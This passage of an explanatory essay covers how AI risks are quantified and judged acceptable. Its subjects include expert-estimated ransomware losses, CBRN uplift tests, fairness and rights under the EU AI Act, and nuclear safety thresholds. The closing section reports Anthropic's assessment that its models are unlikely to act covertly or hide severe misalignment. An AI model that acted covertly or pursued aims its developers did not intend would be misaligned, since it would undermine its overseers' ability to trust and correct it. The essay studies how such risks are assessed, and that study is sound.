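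They could also check part of the result against an industry estimate. The model implies that these groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, that is about $600 million, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. Even a rough check like this is impossible for forecasts of extinction.

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each input. No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminal gangs, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts estimated each input for an attacker whose AI could solve progressively harder hacking tasks, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then estimated again. One expert's estimate for one input was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another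 gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

This took so much expert time that the researchers did it only for the small-firm ransomware model. For the others, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. On the one model that both groups estimated, the human experts expected AI to cause a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger.

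Even the simulated experts' estimates for that model covered a wide range. For attackers using the best AI of October 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, the estimated yearly loss ran from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. (This range comes from 100,000 random draws, while the $102 million for a world without AI comes from multiplying best guesses, so the difference between them does not measure AI's contribution.) The upper figure is about 200 times the lower, a ratio nearly as large as that between the sceptical and concerned forecasters. But someone who disputes this estimate can say which input is wrong and look for better data on it.

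Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, for many reasons. Their model leaves out new defences, cannot represent a wholly new kind of attack, and assumes that criminals have full use of an AI system with no safeguards. Seven of the nine scenarios showed more risk with AI, while espionage by states and ransomware against large firms showed less. The decrease is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the most expensive outcomes.

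Experiments could replace some of this judgement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from an Amazon team, describes how to test whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers compare plans people produce with the model to plans they produce with public tools alone, and set the threshold for concern in advance. They separate help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Such a study can estimate one input, how much the model improves an attacker's plan, but not how many people would attempt an attack. A small study that finds no significant improvement may also have missed a real one.

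The models are more useful for choosing between defences than for judging whether the total risk is acceptable. Because the ransomware model multiplies its inputs, halving the attackers' chance of spreading through a network halves the expected loss, whether there are ten gangs or forty, so a company can act on that result without knowing the total. Murray and colleagues also hope that regulators will one day set limits on expected harm, which would require knowing whether the loss is closer to $8.8 million or $1.75 billion.

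## Estimating severity: harms that resist measurement

The formula also needs a number for how bad each harm would be. People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe at least agree on what a probability is, but the assessors in the hiring example left the severity of discriminatory ranking blank because they didn't agree on what severity meant there. Critics of risk management argue that a harm without a severity figure gets lower priority than every harm that has one, even though nobody has judged it less serious.

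### How a blank becomes a zero

Suppose the company has €30,000 to spend on reducing risks. Its staff propose the security fix from the earlier example, a backup server that would halve the number of outages, and a round of bias testing followed by retraining. The figures are again invented.

| Measure | Cost | Expected saving per year | Saving per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | €15,000 | €20,000 | 1.33 |
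| Backup server | €12,000 | €5,000 | 0.42 |
| Bias testing and retraining | €15,000 | (blank) | (blank) |

A manager who works down the last column buys the security fix and the server, has €3,000 left, and does no bias testing. The server takes more than two years to pay for itself, but it ranks above bias testing because nobody has estimated what bias testing is worth. The manager needed numbers to rank the measures, so the missing estimate had the same effect as a zero. In Excel, a formula that multiplies by an empty cell does return zero, and a sort puts empty cells at the bottom.

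The manager can avoid this without putting an exact price on discrimination. Suppose, as before, that 300 women lose an interview each year because of the program, and that testing and retraining would halve that number. The €15,000 then saves 150 interviews at €100 each, so the manager only has to decide whether losing an interview is worse than losing €100. Economists call this break-even analysis. The US Department of Justice used it in 2010 for rules on access for disabled people. The department could not price the humiliation that wheelchair users avoid when they can use a public toilet safely and alone. But it calculated that the benefits of one requirement would cover its costs if wheelchair users valued such benefits at just under five cents a visit.

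Break-even analysis still requires a count of the people affected. The manager needs to know that the program harms about 300 women, and the company probably won't learn that unless it pays for the test.

### Pricing lives and nature

Environmental and safety regulators met this problem decades before AI developers did. In Daniel Farber's example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no number for the probability of a terrorist attack, which had the same effect as having no number for severity. The agency left attacks out of its environmental review of a store for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in California. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the agency's reasoning, holding that the agency could study likely methods of attack, and the damage each would do, without a numerical probability. Another appeals court later excused the agency in a similar case, mainly on different grounds.

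Regulators can assign a dollar value to harms that have no market price. *Priceless* (2004), by the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, examines how they do it. To value lives, analysts look at wages. If workers accept an extra $600 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $6 million for one expected death, and analysts call this the value of a "statistical life". To value nature, analysts ask households what they would pay to save a species such as the bald eagle, and add up the answers.

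Ackerman and Heinzerling object that the extra pay workers accept for risky jobs is a poor guide to the harm from pollution that nobody agreed to breathe. The total that people say in surveys they would pay to protect eagles is an equally odd price, since nobody thinks a billionaire who paid it should be allowed to wipe eagles out. Ackerman and Heinzerling also criticise discounting, which counts a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death now.

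In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, after pricing only some of the harms this would prevent. It valued the prevented bladder and lung cancers at about $140 million to $198 million a year, against costs of about $180 million to $206 million. It gave no figure for other illnesses linked to arsenic, including skin cancer and heart disease. Counting only the priced benefits, the rule probably cost more than it was worth. The EPA adopted it anyway, partly because of the unpriced benefits, and the next administration suspended the rule for review and then kept it. Officials can therefore give weight to harms they haven't priced, but to do so they have to argue against their own cost-benefit estimate.

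Putting a price on a neglected harm can also get it taken into account. In 1985 the EPA estimated in dollars the damage that leaded petrol did to children's health, and the resulting analysis strongly favoured removing the lead faster. Ackerman and Heinzerling's objections are a stronger argument against treating such figures as a full account of what people lose than against calculating them at all.

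### Why the severity column stays blank

Some harms have no agreed unit of measurement, though courts occasionally put a price on them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) mentions an EU court that ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. That award does not show how a loss of privacy compares in severity with a humiliation.

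Assessors cannot say how unfair a program is until they choose a measure of fairness, and different measures can give different results. Suppose a program shortlists 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews, and all 60 are qualified. By one common measure the program is fair, because both groups have the same chance of an interview. But if 30 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women were qualified, the program shortlisted every qualified man and only 60% of the qualified women, which is unfair by another measure.

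Other harms accumulate gradually. Suppose chatbots answer questions that used to send readers to a local newspaper's website, and each answer costs the paper a fraction of a cent in advertising. After eight years the paper closes, and nobody reports on the town council any more. An assessor at a chatbot company has no single event to enter in the risk register. The worst effects on the council may also come years later, so discounting reduces their weight in the severity estimate.

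Gasiola and colleagues point out that even for simple cumulative harms, the estimate depends on what the assessor counts as the event. If the hiring program handles 40,000 applications a year and has a 0.01% chance of losing each one, it has about a 98% chance of losing at least one during the year. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to look safe will prefer the 0.01% figure.

Rights raise a difficulty that would remain even with perfect measurement. If Northfield refuses to interview women because they are women, European law does not let it defend itself by showing that it saved more money than they lost, however exactly both amounts are measured. The law does allow balancing for some rights and some infringements. A rule that is neutral on its face but happens to disadvantage women can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Freedom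 from torture, by contrast, allows no balancing at all.

### Fundamental rights in a product-safety law

The EU's AI Act requires providers to estimate risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. These rights, set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, range from human dignity to a fair trial. In its 2021 assessment of the draft law, the European Commission concluded that nobody could quantify the effects on them, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Commission has still not published a specific method for calculating risk, so providers have to devise their own.

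In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung trace this to the Commission's 2020 proposal to check high-risk AI systems much as it checks toys, measuring instruments and fertilisers. The Commission largely passed over requests from an expert group that included Yeung for a precautionary approach to unacceptable harms and more protection of democracy and the rule of law. Its 2021 draft put duties on companies but gave no rights to the people the systems assess. The final Act lets those people complain and sometimes demand an explanation, which partly answers this criticism. Smuha and Yeung's objection to the underlying model still applies. A toymaker can check for choking hazards by seeing whether a part fits inside a small cylinder, but no comparable test exists for discrimination.

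Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the law a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that it may deliver too little of both. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, supports this reading by comparing the Act with other EU laws. An organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing personal data in a way that remains very risky despite safeguards. A developer must assess the environmental effects of a large industrial plant, with public participation, before getting consent to build it. By contrast, organisations that must assess effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act file the results and do not have to wait for permission. Gauci, a practising lawyer, advises companies to treat the Act as a law about documentation and testing, with the outright bans as the main exception.

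*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) objects to the Act's tiers, which run from "unacceptable" and "high" risk down to "minimal". It argues that these labels imply somebody has estimated a probability and a severity, which nobody could do for many uses of AI. Fry draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, who argues that regulators often have to rank harms with no common measure, such as poverty and the loss of species. Regulators then rely on their own sense of what matters, and tend to rank harms they have never experienced last. One of Fry's examples is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned pictures of Black women. Such a search tool would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk list.

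Fry is right that the tiers do not come from a calculation. But legislators can decide that recruitment deserves more scrutiny than parcel sorting without claiming to have calculated anything, and they make most laws this way. Fry's argument counts against officials who present the tiers as objective measurements. It is less convincing when it moves from uncertainty to unknown unknowns, because Fry's example is an AI agent that somebody built on GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity, a harm people had identified long before.

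### Can a rights violation be an acceptable residual risk?

Providers must reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable. Critics such as Yeung, who has written with the legal scholar Lee Bygrave about rights as moral boundaries, think this misunderstands the purpose of rights. People have rights partly so that others cannot sacrifice them for a larger total benefit, and a company that sets an acceptable level of violations seems to be making that sacrifice.

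*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the EU's institutions, removes part of the difficulty by distinguishing interference with a right from violation of it. The law ordinarily accepts an interference that can be justified. For example, a company that stores an applicant's phone number interferes with the right to data protection, but it can justify this if it needs the number to call the applicant back and then deletes it. A violation is an interference that cannot be justified, so calling one acceptable would be a contradiction. Only a court can establish that a violation has occurred.

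Residual risk is the chance of a violation, which is different from the violation itself. Any human recruiter might discriminate one day, but nobody concludes that companies must stop hiring. People can accept that chance in advance and still condemn the discrimination when it occurs, provided the victim keeps a claim to redress.

This defence is weaker for a program that handles thousands of people. If the retraining in the hiring example works as planned, about 150 women a year will still lose an interview because of their sex. Selecta cannot name them, but it can predict roughly how many there will be, so the residual risk is now a forecast of violations. A government could make a similar forecast about all the country's human recruiters, but no single recruiter causes all those violations or can prevent them. Selecta can prevent the violations it predicts by changing one program, and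 it profits from selling that program.

### The two-step method applied to hiring

Gasiola and colleagues think rights and measurement can be reconciled. They read the AI Act as weighing interests in two steps. The first weighs the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second weighs that risk against the burden of regulating it. Legislators can ban the system, impose requirements or leave it alone, and they should choose the lightest option that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.

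They add a "severity-first" rule. Assessors first rate severity on a rough scale, such as low to very high, then estimate probabilities only for harms above a threshold. The Act already partly follows this pattern. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, however probable the harm. Purpose matters too, since employers may use AI to read workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons.

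Here is how the method might work for the hiring program, with invented ratings and a threshold of "high".

| Harm | Severity for applicants' rights | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Low: applicants wait a day | None |
| Leak of applicants' data | Medium: strangers learn private details | None |
| Discriminatory ranking | High: applicants lose a chance of work and cannot tell why | Estimate the probability |

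Discrimination now ranks first among the harms, up from last in the manager's budget. To estimate its probability, Selecta submits 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. In 30 pairs, the man makes the shortlist and the woman does not. At that rate, 1.5%, discrimination would affect about 300 of the 20,000 women who apply each year. The assessors accept that saving recruiters' time is a legitimate purpose, but conclude that it does not outweigh the harm, because employers can shortlist people in other ways.

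The second step compares the options. If the program is left alone, 300 women lose an interview. Requirements to test and retrain it would reduce that number to 150 and cost Selecta €15,000. A ban would reduce it to zero, but employers would lose the €500,000 a year the program saves them and would go back to human recruiters, whose bias nobody has measured. An assessor who finds 150 acceptable chooses the requirements, which is broadly how the Act treats recruitment software. An assessor who finds 150 too many must demand stricter requirements or choose the ban.

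The method includes discrimination in the assessment without assigning it a monetary value. It also has legal precedent, because judges already rank harms to rights when they decide that privacy outweighs a business interest in a particular case. But the two steps don't show whether 150 is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method is political, and the choice of that number is at least as political.

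The threshold creates another problem, because assessors no longer estimate the probability of harms below it. A harm that is slight for each person but reaches millions can fail the severity test, and then nobody counts how often it happens. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a social media feed in which each post affects a user's mental health only a little. If assessors screened for probability first, they would catch this harm but might miss a rare disaster.

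A provider can also manipulate the estimate, which the paper calls "risk hacking". One school of statistics estimates probability only from observed cases. A company that collects no data on discrimination would then observe no cases and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, and warn against letting companies choose the method, as the Act largely does now.

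### Harms that arise between systems

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that better estimates would not help, because much of the harm arises from interactions between AI systems, companies, users and the rules. Paz calls this harm emergent, meaning that nobody can find it by examining the parts separately. In the paper's only extended example, a regulator imposes strict requirements on high-risk hiring systems. Companies respond by splitting the decision among a filter, a recommendation tool and a human reviewer, each below the legal threshold. Auditors find nothing wrong with any component, but the whole process still discriminates.

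Paz invented this scenario. The paper says that the pattern has occurred repeatedly, but offers no data and no real case. Arithmetic shows that part of it is at least possible. American guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Suppose a process has three stages, and the women who reach each stage pass it at 85% of the men's rate. Every stage clears the 80% threshold, but over the whole process women succeed at only about 61% of the men's rate (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61).

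An auditor can catch this by comparing who applied with who was hired, and the American guidelines look at the overall result first. The example therefore supports assessing the whole process and does not show that assessment must fail. Current assessments often don't cover the whole process, since most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed test a model in isolation.

Harm that crosses company boundaries is much harder to assess. If fifty employers buy the same program, each may see only one rejected applicant. The applicant has lost access to much of the job market, but no employer has the records to see this. A regulator that combined the records could detect the harm, but a provider examining its own product usually could not. Paz's argument is most convincing here, even without data, because the gap follows from who holds the information.

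Paz wants regulators to map these interactions, simulate new rules before adopting them, and revise them as companies adapt. For each task, somebody must decide which outcomes to watch and how bad they are. If nobody can measure the loss of a newspaper or of a fair chance at work, a simulation will leave it out as well.

### How companies assess rights in practice

FRA's researchers interviewed 38 people about high-risk AI between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven worked for providers, ten for organisations that use the systems and five for organisations that do both; the other twelve were outside experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

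None of the providers or users interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Interviewees tended to overlook the right most closely connected with their own field. Nobody in employment mentioned the right to work, nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. One provider had not developed guidelines on rights because too few customers had asked for them.

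The interviews also show why the severity column is hard to fill in even for people who try. One employer's representative said of bias metrics that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Another interviewee said that a company needs sensitive data about applicants to prove that it does not discriminate, but privacy rules discourage it from collecting them. One provider uses nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity and admits that it is a poor one. Measuring bias does not guarantee action either. One organisation that measured it by sex and age became more aware of the problem but changed none of its procedures.

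The sample is small, and FRA does not claim that it represents the industry. Only seven of the interviews concerned employment. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so the study is a baseline and cannot show that the Act has failed. Its findings suggest that many companies leave rights out because they have not thought about them, and so never reach the question of how to measure them. A checklist could correct that fairly easily, and several interviewees asked for one.

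### Ranking harms without numbers

Defenders of risk management can reply that it never required numbers. Assessors have always been free to write "high" or "low", and the judges in the Diablo Canyon case expected the nuclear regulator to do something similar. FRA itself recommends a qualitative procedure, in which assessors identify the people a system affects, judge how severe and likely the effect on each right is, and decide whether the benefits justify the harm that remains. FRA exists to protect rights, and it evidently considers the language of severity and likelihood compatible with that purpose.

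This is a good answer to the claim that risk assessors must ignore whatever they cannot count. But assessors lose something when they give up numbers, and many organisations conceal the loss by turning the words back into figures. Suppose assessors rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiply the two ratings. A very severe but rare harm scores 4 × 1 = 4, while a moderate harm that is fairly likely scores 2 × 3 = 6 and ranks higher. Some scholars instead recommend severity scales that grow like 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With those values, the scores become 1,000 and 30, and the order reverses, although the assessors have learned nothing new about either harm.

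Even without multiplying severity by likelihood, assessors can rank one harm above another if it is at least as severe and at least as likely, and exceeds it on one of the two. On a grid with four levels of each, this rule ranks 84 of the 120 possible pairs of different cells. In the other 36, one harm is more severe and the other more likely. Sætra and Danaher place such a pair, human extinction and everyday discrimination, on the same matrix. The labels don't show how much extra likelihood makes up for lesser severity, so someone has to judge.

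Assessors may also use the same labels differently. Fry cites research on food safety inspections in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The same EU rules required all four countries to base inspections on risk, but they scored risk by different methods and reached different results. Scientists understand food poisoning far better than they understand harm to dignity, so assessments of AI will probably vary at least as much.

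In the hiring example, verbal labels are enough to correct the order of the manager's list of risks. Discriminatory ranking is more severe than an outage or a leak, and at 300 women a year it is also more likely, so it belongs at the top whatever price anyone puts on it. The manager can now fund the bias testing first. But the labels don't show whether to spend €15,000 or €150,000 on the problem, and the company still has to compare that spending with other uses of the money.

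## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who decides

After retraining, about 150 women a year still miss out on an interview because of the program in the hiring example. A larger test might show that the true number is 130 or 180, but testing could not settle whether Selecta may sell the program.

Measuring a risk does not determine whether it is acceptable, even for deaths, which are much easier to count. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the most that a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should impose on the public. Analysts estimate both risks in the same way, and a death is as bad in either group. But workers are paid for the dangerous work and can, at least in principle, take another job, while people who live near a plant have usually not agreed to the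 risk. Anyone who sets such a limit has to decide who may bear the risk, who should benefit from it, and whether those who bear it must consent.

Regulators also have to decide whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. An accident that kills ten people once in ten years and one that kills a thousand once in a thousand years both kill one person a year on average. Under the Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, so the larger accident counts as worse. This view is reasonable, since a thousand deaths at once can destroy a town, but so is rejecting it on the ground that each victim matters equally.

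Some professional risk analysts now make this point themselves. In *Beyond the Triplet*, a paper for a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) defend probability as indispensable, because without it engineers could only call a system safe or unsafe, even though real components wear out gradually. They also accept that hazards are real whatever anyone thinks of them, since a corrosive chemical corrodes whether or not an analyst has listed it. In their view, choosing which consequences to count and how much harm to tolerate is political. Knowing the probabilities can inform the second choice but doesn't settle it.

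### The science charade

Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) describes how American agencies present such choices as scientific findings. Her argument begins with what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-scientific" questions, which sound scientific but which no practicable experiment can answer. In 1972 he calculated that detecting the genetic effect of one very small dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice. An agency that has to limit such a dose must therefore make an assumption about its effect, for instance that harm is proportional to the dose. Research narrows the range of sensible assumptions, but the agency chooses among them on policy grounds and then publishes the limit as though science had produced it.

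Officials have reasons to present policy choices as technical findings, and some do it without noticing. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical matters, opponents need costly experts to dispute a technical finding, and politicians escape blame for an unpopular limit. The public loses the chance to object because it does not know that a policy choice was made. Agencies may also spend years commissioning studies of a question that no study can answer.

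Kaminski uses the hundredfold safety factor in food regulation as an example. Toxicologists feed a substance to animals, find the highest dose that does no visible harm, and divide it by 100 to get a limit for people. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the human limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out the factor in 1954. Regulators later explained it as ten for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by ten for the differences among people. It came to apply mainly to substances that do not cause cancer, because in 1958 Congress banned food additives that do.

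The factor of 100 has some scientific basis. People vary in how they react to chemicals, and later research on how the body breaks chemicals down gave the two tens some support. But a factor of 50 would have allowed more preservatives and harmed a few more sensitive people, while a factor of 1,000 would have allowed fewer preservatives and harmed fewer people. No experiment could have shown which was best. In 1996 Congress made a choice of this kind openly, so anyone who disagreed with it knew who had made it and why. It told regulators to apply another factor of ten to pesticide residues, to protect infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin was safe.

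The same thing can happen to a threshold for fairness, such as the 80% mark in the American guidelines on selection rates. According to the consultant Dan Biddle's history of the rule, the Californian panel that devised it in the early 1970s settled on 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Some software for detecting bias now uses the ratio as a pass mark, and a developer who reports that a hiring program "passed" may not know that the mark was chosen as a compromise.

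### Starr's thresholds for nuclear power

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on commercial nuclear reactors, was one of the first people to ask systematically how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Starr looked for an answer in people's behaviour. Starr compared deaths with benefits across activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them.

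Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote the limits that Starr later proposed for nuclear power. The upper bound was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per person, which Starr compared to the risks of routine living that people normally accept. The design target was 10⁻⁸, about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The quotation also mistakenly gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is 10⁻⁷. The comparison with natural hazards suggests that 10⁻⁸ is correct, because a common estimate is that those hazards kill about one person in a million each year, and one-hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸, or 0.01 deaths per million. In a population of 100 million who all bore the risk, the upper bound would permit 10,000 deaths a year and the design target would permit one, or ten using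 the mistaken figure.

Starr also considered how to add up harms. Multiplying probability by severity treats one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people each disabled for a day. Starr described an alternative in which each further day counts as a greater harm to the same person than the last, so the year-long disability is worse. On Starr's account, democracies use a mixture of the two methods, while autocracies and armies rely more on the first. The difference also matters in hiring, where a program that rejects one applicant at fifty companies probably does more harm than one that rejects fifty applicants at one company each.

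Starr argued that in a democracy, the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. Elected and accountable people then compare it with the benefits and with public attitudes, and Starr considered it a sign of autocracy when experts make that decision themselves. This division of labour is clear but hard to keep. Starr himself, who had led a reactor company and founded the electricity industry's research institute, proposed numerical limits for reactors. A proposed limit is not binding, but the first plausible number in a debate tends to influence the rest of it.

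Another weakness of the 1969 method is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses about thirty activities and technologies. The participants thought the current risks of most of the thirty were too high.

Governments eventually set different limits for nuclear power. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American regulators expect operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The French limit is 1 in 100,000, though the engineering is much the same in both countries. British regulators rely less on numbers and judge each plant's case individually. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a melted core, 1 in 20,000, would have met the American limit but not the French one.

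### Have AI companies taken over the decision?

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that American thresholds for dangerous technologies came largely from broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Nobody has done the same for AI, so companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken on the task. They say these groups use engineering terms such as "safety cases" and "red-teaming" more loosely than engineers do, and justify lower standards, especially in military systems, by citing a race with China and speculative existential risks. Starr did not lower the standards, although he worked during a real nuclear arms race.

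Their picture of nuclear history is too favourable. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its successor adopted general safety goals only in 1986, almost thirty years after the first commercial plant opened. One goal is to limit a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident to a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents, or roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The public could comment on the draft, but appointed commissioners made the decision.

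Governments have also decided more about AI than the argument implies, because elected legislators have written into law which harms are severe enough to matter. The EU's legislators banned some uses and chose which others count as high-risk. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

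Legislators did not decide how probable such a harm is allowed to be. SB 53 requires each developer to describe the thresholds it uses. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, providers define their own levels of risk, justify them, and stop if the risk is unacceptable by that standard. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and more than two dozen governments agreed to work on shared thresholds. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore right about who sets the threshold for frontier models, but "taking over" is the wrong term for how that happened, because legislators could have set the threshold and left it to the companies.

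Not all AI safety researchers want companies to have this power. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung advised companies to define thresholds for now, but concluded that regulators should ultimately do so. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that fear of losing control of AI has led some researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing development, rather than using existential risk to speed up adoption.

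Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about the race has better evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI safety. Calvin complained, among other things, about a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better, but defended its underlying strategy of raising industry standards by example, which he said works far better for a company at the frontier. An executive who believes this has a reason to accept more risk whenever a competitor gets ahead.

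A recent case in military AI, the main focus of their argument, points the other way. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The company wanted the stricter limit, and officials insisted the decision was theirs. Starr's division of labour would leave the decision to the officials, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes democratic control will always lead to more caution.

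### Three legal tests for enough mitigation

Lawyers often take an older approach and ask whether the responsible party has done enough to reduce a risk. That is easier to judge than whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose Selecta could take three measures, one after another, against leaks of applicants' data, starting with the security fix from the earlier example. All figures are invented, and all costs are annual.

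| Measure | Yearly chance of a leak afterwards | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Cost ÷ reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | 1% | €15,000 | €20,000 | 0.75 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | 0.5% | €25,000 | €10,000 | 2.5 |
| Separate hardware for each customer | 0.25% | €500,000 | €5,000 | 100 |

Under a test of reasonableness, Selecta must buy the security fix and may stop there. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. In his version, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts usually apply the idea loosely, without figures.

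British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio, but a cost 2.5 times the benefit would probably not count as grossly disproportionate, so Selecta would also have to pay for the monitoring. It could refuse the separate hardware. Regulators usually combine this test with an upper limit, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000, above which they will not ordinarily tolerate a risk, however much it would cost to reduce.

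If Selecta must reduce the risk "as far as possible", it has to buy all three and then look for a fourth. That phrase comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines how the same words had worked for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the European version then ruled out economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew any longer how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing costs against benefits, but in a separate document.

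That advice is a small example of a science charade. Under the strictest test, the file made it look as if cost played no part, while the real decision was made where regulators would not see it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would require providers to judge risks "reasonably" and to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. If a company has to give its reasons for stopping, others can at least criticize them.

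The final text of Article 9 is a compromise. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which was Parliament's phrase, but that paragraph omits the words about reasonable judgement and outside stakeholders. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads it as a form of ALARP, in which the banned uses are intolerable and the risks of other uses must be reduced until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate. This reading would make the law workable, and another paragraph does mention an "appropriate balance". But "technically feasible" does not ordinarily mean "affordable", so a cautious provider cannot rely on this reading until a court rules on it.

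All three tests are harder to apply to discrimination. Calculating the reduction in expected loss, the fourth column of the table, requires putting a price on the harm, and European law does not let a company pay to violate some rights, whatever the amount. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for bias or loss of privacy and leaves much of that choice to developers, standards bodies and regulators. Even where the calculation can be done, the tests compare the company's costs with other people's losses, regardless of whether those people agreed.

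Some developers would instead accept a system once it makes no more mistakes than the average person doing the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this threshold for safety-critical uses because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection also applies to hiring. Biased recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another, but a program repeats the same error at every company that buys it. Even if the program's average error rate equaled the recruiters', the worst-treated applicant could be much worse off.

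### How Anthropic reaches a verdict

Frontier developers mostly judge the severe risks of their most capable models by standards they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and aims to ensure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs for the world at large. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

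Under this policy the company publishes risk reports. In one part of its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), from August, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued for this conclusion from claims graded in words rather than calculating it from probabilities. For example, it judged its models "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly, and "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere.

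Four further claims support the "very unlikely" judgment. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the company's actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

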